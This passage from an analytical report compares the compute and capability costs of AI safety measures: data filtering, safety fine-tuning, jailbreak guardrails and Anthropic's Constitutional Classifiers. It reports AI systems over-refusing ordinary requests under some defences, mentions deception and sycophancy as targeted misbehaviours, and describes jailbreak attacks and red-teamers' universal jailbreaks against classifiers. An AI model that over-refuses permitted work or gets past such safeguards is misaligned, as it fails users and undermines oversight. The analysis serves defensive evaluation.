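About 0.59 points of the 0.83% paid for building the filter, and 0.25 points paid for running it. Neither part depends on the size of the model that trains on the filtered text. If F is the fixed cost in FLOPs, f the classifier's average cost per token of corpus, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, then:

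overhead = F ÷ (8.32 × P × D) + f ÷ (8.32 × P)

The team measured the figure of 8.32 training FLOPs per parameter per token themselves. For a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, the fixed part would fall by a factor of 100 as a share of training compute and the running part by a factor of 10, for a total of about 0.03%. O'Brien and colleagues also expect that the share may fall for larger models, though they didn't train one to check.

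This assumes that the same filter is good enough. This corpus was in English, but a frontier developer would probably want to filter text in many languages and for several dangerous subjects, each with its own word list and classifier. It might also need a larger classifier. Even if every item increased tenfold, the total for the larger model would be only 0.3%, so the conclusion that filtering takes few FLOPs seems likely to hold. The capability results are less certain to carry over, because these models were weaker than other open models of their size and had no chat training.

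The 0.83% also depends on a high estimate of training compute. The usual estimate is 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. The team's is higher mainly because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory and counted the repeated work as training. With the usual estimate, the same filter uses 1.16% as much compute as training.

Filtering added 18% to the machine time needed to train one model, more than twenty times its share of FLOPs. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 GPU-hours, and training took 15,632. Averaged over the filtering run, the classifier's FLOPs per second were about 1% of the rate the chips achieved in training, so the chips must have been idle or badly used for most of the run. Anyone renting them by the hour would still pay for that time. The chips may have been waiting for the word search, which needs no GPU, but the paper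 doesn't break down the time. A better-organised run could surely take fewer GPU-hours, and they can be spread across all the models that train on the filtered data.

O'Brien and colleagues also didn't have to pay for the labels their filter relied on, because experts had already sorted the papers for the WMDP project. That project reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which also cover cyberattacks. The contract for all of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs came to $476,000, so a team that had to commission similar labels for a new subject could spend an amount of the same order on labels as on compute. O'Brien and colleagues also used donated GPUs to develop the filters, and their FLOP total doesn't include filters they tried and abandoned.

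### Safety training for reasoning models

Apart from the DROP result, neither of these papers found a large loss of general ability in its final model. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did, in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers studied three 32-billion-parameter models built from the same base model. They fine-tuned each one for five passes over 1,000 examples of harmful questions, using two kinds of data. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought.

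The table shows the change in percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and in the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | DirectRefusal: GPQA | DirectRefusal: harmful answers | SafeChain: GPQA | SafeChain: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | −23.2 | −59.6 | −7.1 | −29.6 |
| DeepSeek32B | −15.2 | −44.4 | −1.0 | −8.6 |
| LIMO32B | −14.6 | −28.3 | −8.1 | +1.0 |

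Safety training with DirectRefusal cut s1.1-32B's average over three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the base model scored before reasoning training. With SafeChain, LIMO32B lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues also report training time and memory use. On eight H200 chips, DirectRefusal took 0.167 hours and SafeChain took 0.245 hours and 3% more memory. They correctly conclude that DirectRefusal has better system efficiency, but it saves only about 0.6 GPU-hours, and on s1.1-32B it lowered average reasoning accuracy by 24 points more than SafeChain did. A developer would accept the extra minutes to avoid that loss, though SafeChain also leaves many more harmful answers.

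Readers need both the resources used in training and the change in capability, and this paper reports them for the same models. The training figures, given in hours and gigabytes on one machine, exclude data generation. They therefore leave out the compute used by DeepSeek-R1 70B, a larger model, to generate SafeChain's chains of thought.

That omission matters more as researchers try to lower the tax with better data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several such attempts. RealSafe-R1 takes safety reasoning from an existing model and filters it for quality, while RPSA freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. RealSafe-R1 uses compute to generate data to try to lose less capability, much as OpenAI used compute to train on extra pretraining passages. If a paper reports only the improved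 benchmark score, readers can't see how much extra compute the improvement took.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice of general performance that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, and notes that even the best remedies leave a slight loss. "Inevitably" is too strong for a definition, because whether a loss occurs has to be determined by experiment. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, and DeepSeek32B lost only one point with SafeChain, although it gained little safety. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss was small because SafeChain's text resembles the model's own output.

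A paper's definitions can also leave out compute. The method in *SAVeR²* has three stages: fine-tuning the model to reason about safety, selecting training examples of moderate difficulty, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. All three take compute, but the paper's safety tax measures only lost reasoning score, so it can be zero however much compute they use.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, AI systems invent training methods and data to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target. The abstract describes general capability as "largely"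 preserved, but gives no figures for capability or compute.

For automated research like this, the compute used in the winning training run would be a poor guide to the total, because the systems search by proposing and testing methods, and the rejected attempts use compute too. The human side of the comparison took at most 224 working hours. A fair comparison would set those hours against the compute for the whole search, including the AI systems' own inference.

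## Jailbreak defences measured again under common conditions

Jailbreak defences are meant to stop prompts from getting round a model's safety training. They may block a suspicious prompt, monitor the model's internal signals, check the finished answer, or add safety instructions to the prompt. Nearly all operate when the model is used, unlike the training methods in the last section.

Two studies have tested many defences under a single protocol, so their figures are easier to compare than those from separate papers. The studies report different results for some defences, mostly because they tested different versions of them.

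### Thirteen guardrails on two models

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared guardrails, which are defences that sit outside the model and do not change its weights. Five of the six authors also developed the guardrail SelfDefend, which came third in the paper's overall ranking.

Their framework covers security, efficiency and utility. They measure security by the attack success rate, which counts a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail lets it through and the model then gives a harmful answer. They also report how many attacks get past the guardrail, whatever the model does next. They measure utility by the false refusal rate. For efficiency, they report the extra delay, calculated as before from average response times, and the added GPU memory, which is the peak memory use with the guardrail minus the peak without it.

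The team tested nine guardrails, four of them in two versions, on Nvidia H800 chips. The tests used nine kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, which has much weaker safety training. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The team measured false refusals on 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic.

Wang and colleagues rank the guardrails on a normalised scale. The table's last three columns restate that scale, with 0 as the lowest cost measured for any guardrail on the toxic-looking prompts and 100 as the highest. "Prompt" and "answer" show what each guardrail checks.

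| Guardrail | Attack success, Llama 3 | Attack success, Vicuna | Delay | Memory | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% | – | – | – |
| GuardReasoner, prompt | 13.5% | 15.6% | 82 | 100 | 44 |
| GuardReasoner, answer | 14.1% | 19.2% | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| WildGuard, prompt | 14.3% | 18.5% | 12 | 59 | 54 |
| GradientCuff | 14.8% | 41.1% | 76 | 0 | 45 |
| SelfDefend, intent | 15.0% | 19.9% | 3 | 27 | 39 |
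| WildGuard, answer | 15.8% | 22.5% | 26 | 59 | 9 |
| SelfDefend, direct | 16.0% | 24.0% | 2 | 27 | 100 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| GradSafe | 22.4% | 63.9% | 13 | 66 | 14 |
| Llama Guard, answer | 22.5% | 50.3% | 5 | 29 | 5 |
| Llama Guard, prompt | 22.7% | 50.6% | 0 | 28 | 24 |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 57.0% | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 53.7% | 18 | 1 | 51 |

A false-refusal score of 100 means a false-refusal rate of 22.1%. Guardrails with a memory score of 0 add almost no memory, so Llama Guard uses a little over a quarter as much memory as GuardReasoner. Apart from GuardReasoner and GradientCuff, most guardrails add about half a second or less.

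GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. When used to check prompts, it had the lowest average attack success on both Llama 3 and Vicuna, but also one of the longest delays and the largest memory use. WildGuard, a moderation model that doesn't reason first, came within 0.8 percentage points of it on Llama 3 with a small fraction of the delay. On Vicuna the gap was 2.9 points, which might justify GuardReasoner's longer delay.

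A guardrail adds less protection to a model that already refuses most attacks. Out of every hundred attacks, GuardReasoner stopped about 49 that would have succeeded against Vicuna but only about 10 that would have succeeded against Llama 3, which refused most of them on its own.

The delay measure can also make a guardrail look faster when it refuses harmless requests, because blocking a prompt saves the time the model would have spent answering it. Suppose an answer takes 5 seconds, and a guardrail spends half a second on each prompt before the model starts. If it wrongly blocks 20% of harmless prompts, the average response time is 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.5 seconds. The measured extra delay is then minus half a second, although everyone who gets an answer waits half a second longer. Delay on harmless requests should be averaged over only those that the guardrail allows.

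Wang and colleagues rank the guardrails by averaging five normalised scores: two for security and one each for delay, memory and false refusals. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters, comes first with 0.83, and GuardReasoner on prompts comes last with 0.51. By the same formula, a guardrail that did nothing would score about 0.68, higher than seven of the thirteen, because it would lose most of the marks for security but get nearly full marks for delay, memory and false refusals. Wang and colleagues say that the best choice depends on the deployment. The separate columns are a much better guide to that choice than the average.

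### Eleven defences on six models

Zhang and colleagues tested a wider mix of defences, including several that only change the prompt. They measured token counts, time and energy use on ordinary questions from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. Without a defence, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67 input tokens, 504 output tokens, 12.5 seconds and 3,005 joules per question. The table shows how each defence changed those figures.

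| Defence | Input tokens | Output tokens | Latency | Energy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | +500% | +498% | +502% | +495% | +498% |
| Intention Analysis | +760% | +26% | +32% | +29% | +50% |
| Self-Exam | +826% | +11% | +12% | +12% | +37% |
| Llama Guard | +1,071% | 0% | −1% | −1% | +34% |
| PriorityGoal | +1,104% | −2% | −1% | +3% | +33% |
| Self-Paraphrase | +172% | +13% | +13% | +14% | +18% |
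| Self-Defend | +218% | +6% | +8% | +8% | +12% |
| Perplexity filter | +14% | +8% | +8% | +9% | +8% |
| Retokenization | +78% | −9% | −9% | −8% | −6% |
| Self-Reminder | +61% | −10% | −10% | −8% | −7% |
| ICD | +78% | −19% | −19% | −18% | −16% |

Zhang and colleagues grade price only as strong, weak or negligible, so the price column is calculated from their token counts. The calculation assumes that an output token costs four times as much as an input token and that token prices are the same for every model. SmoothLLM multiplies both input and output tokens by six, so its price rises sixfold whatever the ratio between token prices. Llama Guard's price overhead depends on that ratio, and would be 126% if input and output tokens cost the same.

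Llama Guard adds more than 700 input tokens but no measurable time. This is plausible because a 7-billion-parameter checker needs about 10 trillion FLOPs to process 700 tokens, which would take an A100 a few hundredths of a second at full speed. The total number of tokens is therefore a poor guide to latency, since models process input tokens much faster than they generate output tokens.

Answers became 19% shorter with ICD, which is the only reason it appears to save money. This is a saving only if users did not want the missing text.

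The perplexity filter's 8% increase in latency is also unexpected. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and the filter blocks prompts that score too high. That shouldn't lengthen the answers, yet they grew by 8%. The time per output token was 24.7 milliseconds with and without the filter, so the longer answers account for all the extra latency, and the filter's own running time isn't visible in the total. The answers may be longer because the averages exclude blocked prompts and the prompts that passed needed longer answers.

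### Three defences that fail on different measures

SmoothLLM, Self-Defend and the perplexity filter each score well on some measures and poorly on others. The table gives the range of rates across all six models. The mathematics scores are from GSM8K, a set of school problems, and are listed in the order Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.

| Defence | Unsafe requests accepted | Ordinary requests refused | Dangerous-looking but harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
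|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5–31.5% | 1.6–2.8% | 0.4–8.0% | 81, 55, 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 7.0–28.1% | 1.6–4.7% | 2.4–15.2% | 55, 44, 72% |
| Self-Defend | 0.0–8.5% | 4.4–67.7% | 17.2–80.8% | 81, 1, 50% |
| Perplexity filter | 7.0–28.0% | 42.9–44.9% | 11.6–20.4% | 81, 55, 80% |

The refusal rates include only full refusals. Zhang and colleagues also list partial refusals, but for some models that column seems to include the full ones. In one row, the two rates add up to 111%.

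SmoothLLM rarely makes a model refuse ordinary requests. Its main failing is that it multiplies the tokens, time and energy needed to run the model by six. It also lowers Llama's mathematics score by 26 points.

Self-Defend blocks more unsafe requests than any other defence and adds only 8% to latency on Llama. But with Mistral it refuses two-thirds of ordinary requests and nearly all the mathematics problems. Its results vary widely between models, probably because each model judges its own prompts and some models do this badly. The checkers in Wang and colleagues' study refused at most 22.1% of the toxic-looking prompts.

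The perplexity filter leaves all three mathematics scores unchanged because the benchmark contains no prompts that the filter would block, but it refuses more than 40% of ordinary requests on every model. A service that refused that many would quickly lose its users. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless recommend perplexity filters as often "the safest default" for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and take little compute to run.

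In Wang and colleagues' study, the perplexity filter had the fewest false refusals of any guardrail. They set its threshold at the highest perplexity found in a list of plainly worded harmful requests, so it blocked almost nothing written in normal sentences. It also missed every prompt in eight of the nine kinds of attack on Llama 3, but the filter's other setting is unusable for most customers. The filter's false-refusal rate therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

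The security results also need qualifying, because Zhang and colleagues' unsafe requests are direct questions rather than jailbreaks, so the test understates the benefit of defences against adversarial text. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for an adversarial string of characters, from 89% to 14%, and the perplexity filter reduced it to 3%. Both defences work as intended, at least against that kind of attack.

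Testing capability on one benchmark isn't enough either, because it can miss losses in other subjects. Llama Guard left Llama's mathematics score at 81% but lowered its score on health questions from 53% to 15% and on law questions from 31% to 9%.

### What happens with a larger model

All the models in these two studies are far smaller than frontier models. Whether the overheads carry over to models of that size depends on which part of the system does the extra work.

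A separate checker takes the same time whatever model it protects, so its share of the total time should be smaller for slower models. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this on models that handle both images and text. The paper's defence uses a small detector to score each request for risk. The defence sends low-risk requests straight to the model, refuses high-risk ones, and adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt for those in between.

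| Model | Without the defence | With it | Added time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.74 s | 0.87 s | 0.13 s | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.96 s | 1.11 s | 0.15 s | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.34 s | 1.52 s | 0.18 s | 13.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2.11 s | 2.34 s | 0.23 s | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 2.86 s | 3.13 s | 0.27 s | 9.4% |

The paper attributes the falling overhead to the detector's nearly constant cost. That is only part of the story, because the added time doubles from the top of the table to the bottom. If it had stayed at 0.13 seconds, the overhead on the 30B model would have been 4.5%. If T is the response time without the defence, a straight line fits all five rows to within about 0.01 seconds:

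added time ≈ 0.08 s + 6.6% of T

The 0.08 seconds is presumably the detector's running time. The part that grows probably comes from the extra text in the prompt, which the main model has to process. On a model that takes 10 seconds, the formula gives an overhead of 7.4%, while a fixed 0.13 seconds would be 1.3%. Five timings on small models can't establish which estimate is right for a frontier model, but they suggest that the overhead won't fall to zero.

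The 30B model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. It therefore needs only about one and a half times as many FLOPs per token as the 2B model, although it took nearly four times as long. If both models processed the same number of tokens, the detector's share of computation would fall by only a third between the 2B and 30B models. A developer who extrapolates from the latency column would underestimate the detector's extra computation.

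A method that reruns the main model doesn't have a lower relative latency overhead when that model is slower. In Zhang and colleagues' results, SmoothLLM raised answer times from 8.0 to 46.7 seconds on Qwen2 and from 25.2 to 150.1 seconds on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Across all six models, it multiplied latency by between 5.8 and 6.1.

In terms of computation, the contrast is between these two formulas:

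overhead of a separate checker = (checker's parameters × tokens it processes) ÷ (model's parameters × tokens it processes)

overhead of running the model k times = k − 1

In the earlier SelfDefend example, a 7-billion-parameter checker added at least 67% to the computation of a model its own size. If the model used 700 billion parameters per token, the same checker would add 0.67%. Running the model six times adds 500% at either model size. GradientCuff is probably closer to SmoothLLM in this respect, since it analyses the protected model's own gradients. It adds no memory, but its long delay would grow with the model.

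The low figure for a separate checker assumes that a small checker can protect a much more capable model. It might not, because a frontier model may understand a disguised request that the checker can't. Developers may then need a larger checker, and the overhead would stop falling. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, both much larger than the models above, to plan the actions of simulated household robots. The choice of checker still affected the delay. Simple rules added almost none, trained classifiers added a little, and guardrails that used language models for their checks were the slowest.

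Better safety training can also reduce how much a defence helps on a frontier model, though this depends on the attack. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that adds one example of a refusal to the end of the prompt. The defence cut the success rate of the attack it was designed for from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o. Another attack succeeded on GPT-4o 89.3% of the time without the defence and never with it. Costs and benefits measured on a small model may therefore not hold for a large one.

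The best evidence would come from a defence running on a frontier model. Wang and colleagues catalogued one candidate, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but didn't test it.

### Batching, caching and research code

The sixfold latency in Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that SmoothLLM's copies ran one after another. Running them together in one batch can take little longer than running a single copy. Batching may explain why SmoothLLM's delay was fairly short in Wang and colleagues' study. But on a busy server the extra copies take up places in the batch that other users' requests could have had, so throughput could still fall to about a sixth.

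Caching can reduce the overhead of defences that add the same text to every prompt. PriorityGoal, which tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, adds about 740 input tokens. If that text comes before the user's prompt, a server can process it once and reuse the stored result. This would remove most of the 33% price overhead if the developer pays only for new computation. If the text comes after the prompt, the server has to process it again each time.

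A defence may work less well in the position where a server can cache it. Chen and colleagues tried their example of a refusal in different places in the prompt. It lowered attack success only from 63.5% to 58.0% at the start, where a server could cache it, but to the 4.2% mentioned above at the end. Their example is short, so processing it without caching took only about 0.05 seconds, but a longer text would take more time.

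Chen and colleagues also timed other defences on Llama-3.1-8B, using a long prompt. Ten safety examples added about 0.3 seconds, a perplexity filter about 0.9, and goal prioritisation about 7.5. But Zhang and colleagues found that PriorityGoal, apparently the same idea, made Llama-3.1-8B 0.13 seconds faster, so a developer who looked up the method by name could find either figure. Chen and colleagues' version generates five answers and ranks them, so it reruns the main model, while Zhang and colleagues' version mainly lengthens the prompt.

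Slow research code can make a check's relative overhead look small. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V2-Lite produced 18 tokens a second and Llama-3.1-8B produced 40, although DeepSeek-V2-Lite is a mixture-of-experts model designed to be efficient. The software probably slowed it down. If better serving software made the model four times as fast but did not speed up the check, the overhead of a 0.9-second perplexity check on a 12.5-second answer would rise from 7% to 29%.

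## Constitutional Classifiers: one developer's defence costed twice

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published costs for two generations of one jailbreak defence, in papers a year apart. Both papers include figures from commercial traffic, which the comparisons in the last section lacked. The second system uses far less compute than the first, but the papers measure cost against different baselines, so a developer can't tell directly from them how much the defence would add to its bill.

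### How the 2025 system works

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two classifiers to stop people from getting weapons information out of Claude. They began with a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote prompts and answers from this list, and the team translated, paraphrased and disguised them to add variety. The classifiers were two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, trained on these examples to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

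The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as Sonnet generates it, and after each token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, generation stops. Users can therefore watch the text appear instead of waiting for a check on the finished answer.

The classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. The paper reports a 23.7% inference overhead and a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals.

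### Where the two figures come from

Sharma and colleagues calculated the overhead from prices and didn't measure it on a server. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and found an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. They then applied the prices that Anthropic charges outside developers for each model. At the time, Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Haiku cost $0.80 per million input tokens. For a million average exchanges, this gives:

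Sonnet: 19,323 × $3 + 607 × $15 ≈ $67,100

both classifiers: (19,323 + 607) × $0.80 ≈ $15,900

overhead: 15,900 ÷ 67,100 ≈ 24%

So the 23.7% is a ratio of prices, which include profit margins, and could differ from the ratio of FLOPs. It also depends on the prompts being long. With the 1,000-token prompt and 500-token answer used earlier, the same prices give an overhead of about 11%, because Sonnet's expensive output tokens make up more of the bill.

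The estimate is probably low for the system as designed. For simplicity, the team assumed that the output classifier reads each finished answer, and charged its tokens at the input rate. In use, the classifier reads the answer as Sonnet writes it. This is closer to decode than to prefill and uses the hardware less efficiently. If the classifier's tokens were charged at Haiku's output price of $4 per million, the overhead would be 27%.

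The refusal figure was measured on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users. The rise of 0.38 percentage points amounts to only 19 conversations, so with sampling error alone the true rise could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points. The rise was larger for questions about chemistry, so the added refusals affect students and chemists more than other users.

### The system that the red-teamers attacked

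The abstract of the 2025 paper also reports more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, in which Anthropic offered cash rewards for breaking the defence. No participant found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a subject. But they were attacking an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic and used classifiers as large as the model they guarded. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that the prototype had a high compute overhead, but gave no figure. The price method above gives an estimate of about 89%.

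The system with lower costs covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic. As with InstructGPT, the best safety result and the lowest costs come from different versions, and a reader of the abstract could easily assume they come from the same one.

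The 2025 abstract says that the classifiers "maintain deployment viability". A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) said that the same overhead and refusal rate had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Several people worked on both papers, so they were revising their own judgement. Neither paper says how much overhead a product could bear.

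### Reading the whole exchange

Attackers had found ways past classifiers that judged the prompt and the answer separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore began the redesign by replacing the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. This used about 50% more compute than the previous system.

They attribute the increase to the size of the model that reads the answers. The exchange classifier is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the "last-generation" system they compared it with used a smaller internal model for that job. So their last-generation system isn't quite the 2025 one, in which both classifiers were Haiku.

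The 50% increase is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 estimate. By the price method, reading the answers made up only 3% of the classifiers' cost, because the prompts are so much longer. Using a larger model to read the answers could raise the total by half only if that reading made up at least a third of the exchange classifier's cost. Checking an answer in small batches as it appears may cost far more per token than the 2025 method assumed, or the later traffic may have had shorter prompts. If the first explanation is right, the 2025 system's overhead could have been 35% or more.

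### The cascade

Most people who use a chatbot aren't asking about weapons, so running a good classifier on every exchange wastes most of the compute. The next version was a cascade, in which a small first-stage classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger second-stage classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage can have a high false-alarm rate because an alarm triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

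The cost of a cascade depends on the cost of each stage, c₁ and c₂, and on the share of traffic f that reaches the second:

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute and the second uses 3, the average total is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first stage accounts for 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%, of that total, which is the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

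They also report that the whole cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier, and that the updated second stage alone would have used 3 times less. These two factors don't fit the other figures. If the new second stage uses 3 units of compute and the old exchange classifier used three times as much, the old one used 9 units, and a cascade using 1.3 units should use 6.9 times less. A factor of 5.4 would mean that the old classifier used only 7 units, and that the new second stage uses 2.3 times less, not 3.

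Rounding could explain the gap, but only if the inputs were fairly far from their published values. All the factors agree if the first stage uses 43% as much compute as the second and 13% of traffic reaches the second stage, but it is a stretch to call 43% "approximately one-third". The cascade may also use compute that the formula leaves out, such as for passing an exchange between stages. The paper doesn't settle the question, though the practical difference is small. The cascade used 28% as much compute as the last-generation system by the reported factor, and would have used 22% by the calculated one.

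Of the 5.4-fold reduction, a factor of 3 came from a newer model and better serving software, which a developer might get without a cascade. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of 1.8 (5.4 ÷ 3). A developer whose classifier already runs efficiently should expect a factor near 1.8 or 2.3 rather than 5.4.

The first stage used 77% of the compute, so sending less traffic to the second stage could save at most another 23%. A larger saving required a first stage that used less compute.

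### Probes that reuse the model's own work

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, here that an exchange is harmful. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic.

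Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, as an example. They calculate that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The guarded model itself takes 54 billion FLOPs per token, so the probe adds 0.0007%.

Anthropic researchers had already tried this on prompts. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that their probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the guarded model. They hadn't tested the probes against direct attacks, and warned that a cascade might be easier to attack, since a prompt that the weak first stage misclassifies as harmless never reaches the strong second one.

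The 2026 probe uses all the layers and also monitors the answer. To keep one odd token from triggering it, the team averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training and used a running average in deployment. On about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red-teaming, the probe did nearly as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which the paper mentions in one sentence without giving a number.

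The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. For those exchanges, the final score weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

This time the reported figures are consistent. If the probe adds no compute and the second stage still uses 3 units, the new system uses 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units. The cascade's 1.3 units are 7.9 times that, close to the reported factor of roughly 8. Multiplying 7.9 by 5.4 gives 43, which agrees with the reported saving of over 40 times compared with the exchange classifier.

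| System | Cost relative to last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper also reports a hundredfold reduction in compute, from an experiment on saved exchanges. The baseline there is the compute needed to run the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic. With 5.5% of real traffic reaching that classifier, the reduction against the same baseline is about 18-fold. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives the cascade's 5.4-fold reduction as the main result and treats probes as a further experiment. Someone citing the paper for its compute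 reduction could therefore write 5.4, 40 or 100, all of which are published figures.

### Three and a half per cent of what?

The final system's 3.5% is relative to the last-generation classifiers. It is easy to misread as the overhead on the guarded model, especially since the table in the paper calls it "relative compute overhead". If the last-generation classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 system did, the new overhead is:

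3.5% × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

The condition is doubtful because the last-generation system used a smaller output classifier than the 2025 one, the guarded models have changed, and the 23.7% figure may have been too low.

Anthropic's announcement of the new system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the overhead as about 1%. This is close to the 0.8% figure, but the baseline is different again. The 1% is for the system "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", while the deployment test was on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model on which the same check would be a larger share of the cost.

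| Calculation | Guarded model | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% of the 2025 overhead | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's announcement | Claude Opus 4 | about 1% |
| 2025 price method, with Haiku 4.5 reading 5.5% of exchanges | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% |

The last row uses the token counts from 2025 and list prices of $1 per million input tokens for Haiku 4.5 and $3 and $15 for Sonnet 4.5's input and output. A less favourable estimate comes from Opus 4's list prices, which were five times those of Sonnet 4.5. If prices are a fair guide to compute, a check that adds 1% to Opus 4's compute would add about 5% to Sonnet 4.5's, which is still far below 23.7%. The saving is real, but its size on the model that Anthropic tested is uncertain by a factor of several. Anthropic could remove that uncertainty by publishing one number.

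### A month on real traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the new system as a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions on real traffic without affecting what users saw. It would have refused 0.05% of queries.

The announcement describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get weapons information, so the false refusal rate is probably a little lower than 0.05%.

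Anthropic also reports an 87% drop from the original system, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025. But this compares a month of queries covering four kinds of weapon with 19 conversations and a constitution about chemical weapons only. In the 2026 paper's own table, the last-generation system refused 0.073% of traffic. The drop from that system is about 32%, so the choice of baseline again makes more difference than the redesign. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less traffic than the final system.

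The robustness result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 queries on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack got answers to all eight at that level. The rate of 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries is the lowest of the four systems.

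With only one discovery, though, the rate could easily be luck. At the last-generation system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries are independent, one or none would still turn up about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns, and gave later red-teamers sample questions and marking schemes, which should have made the newer systems easier to attack. The low-compute system is probably at least as robust as the high-compute ones, but the evidence is too weak to rank the last three systems. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort.

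### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

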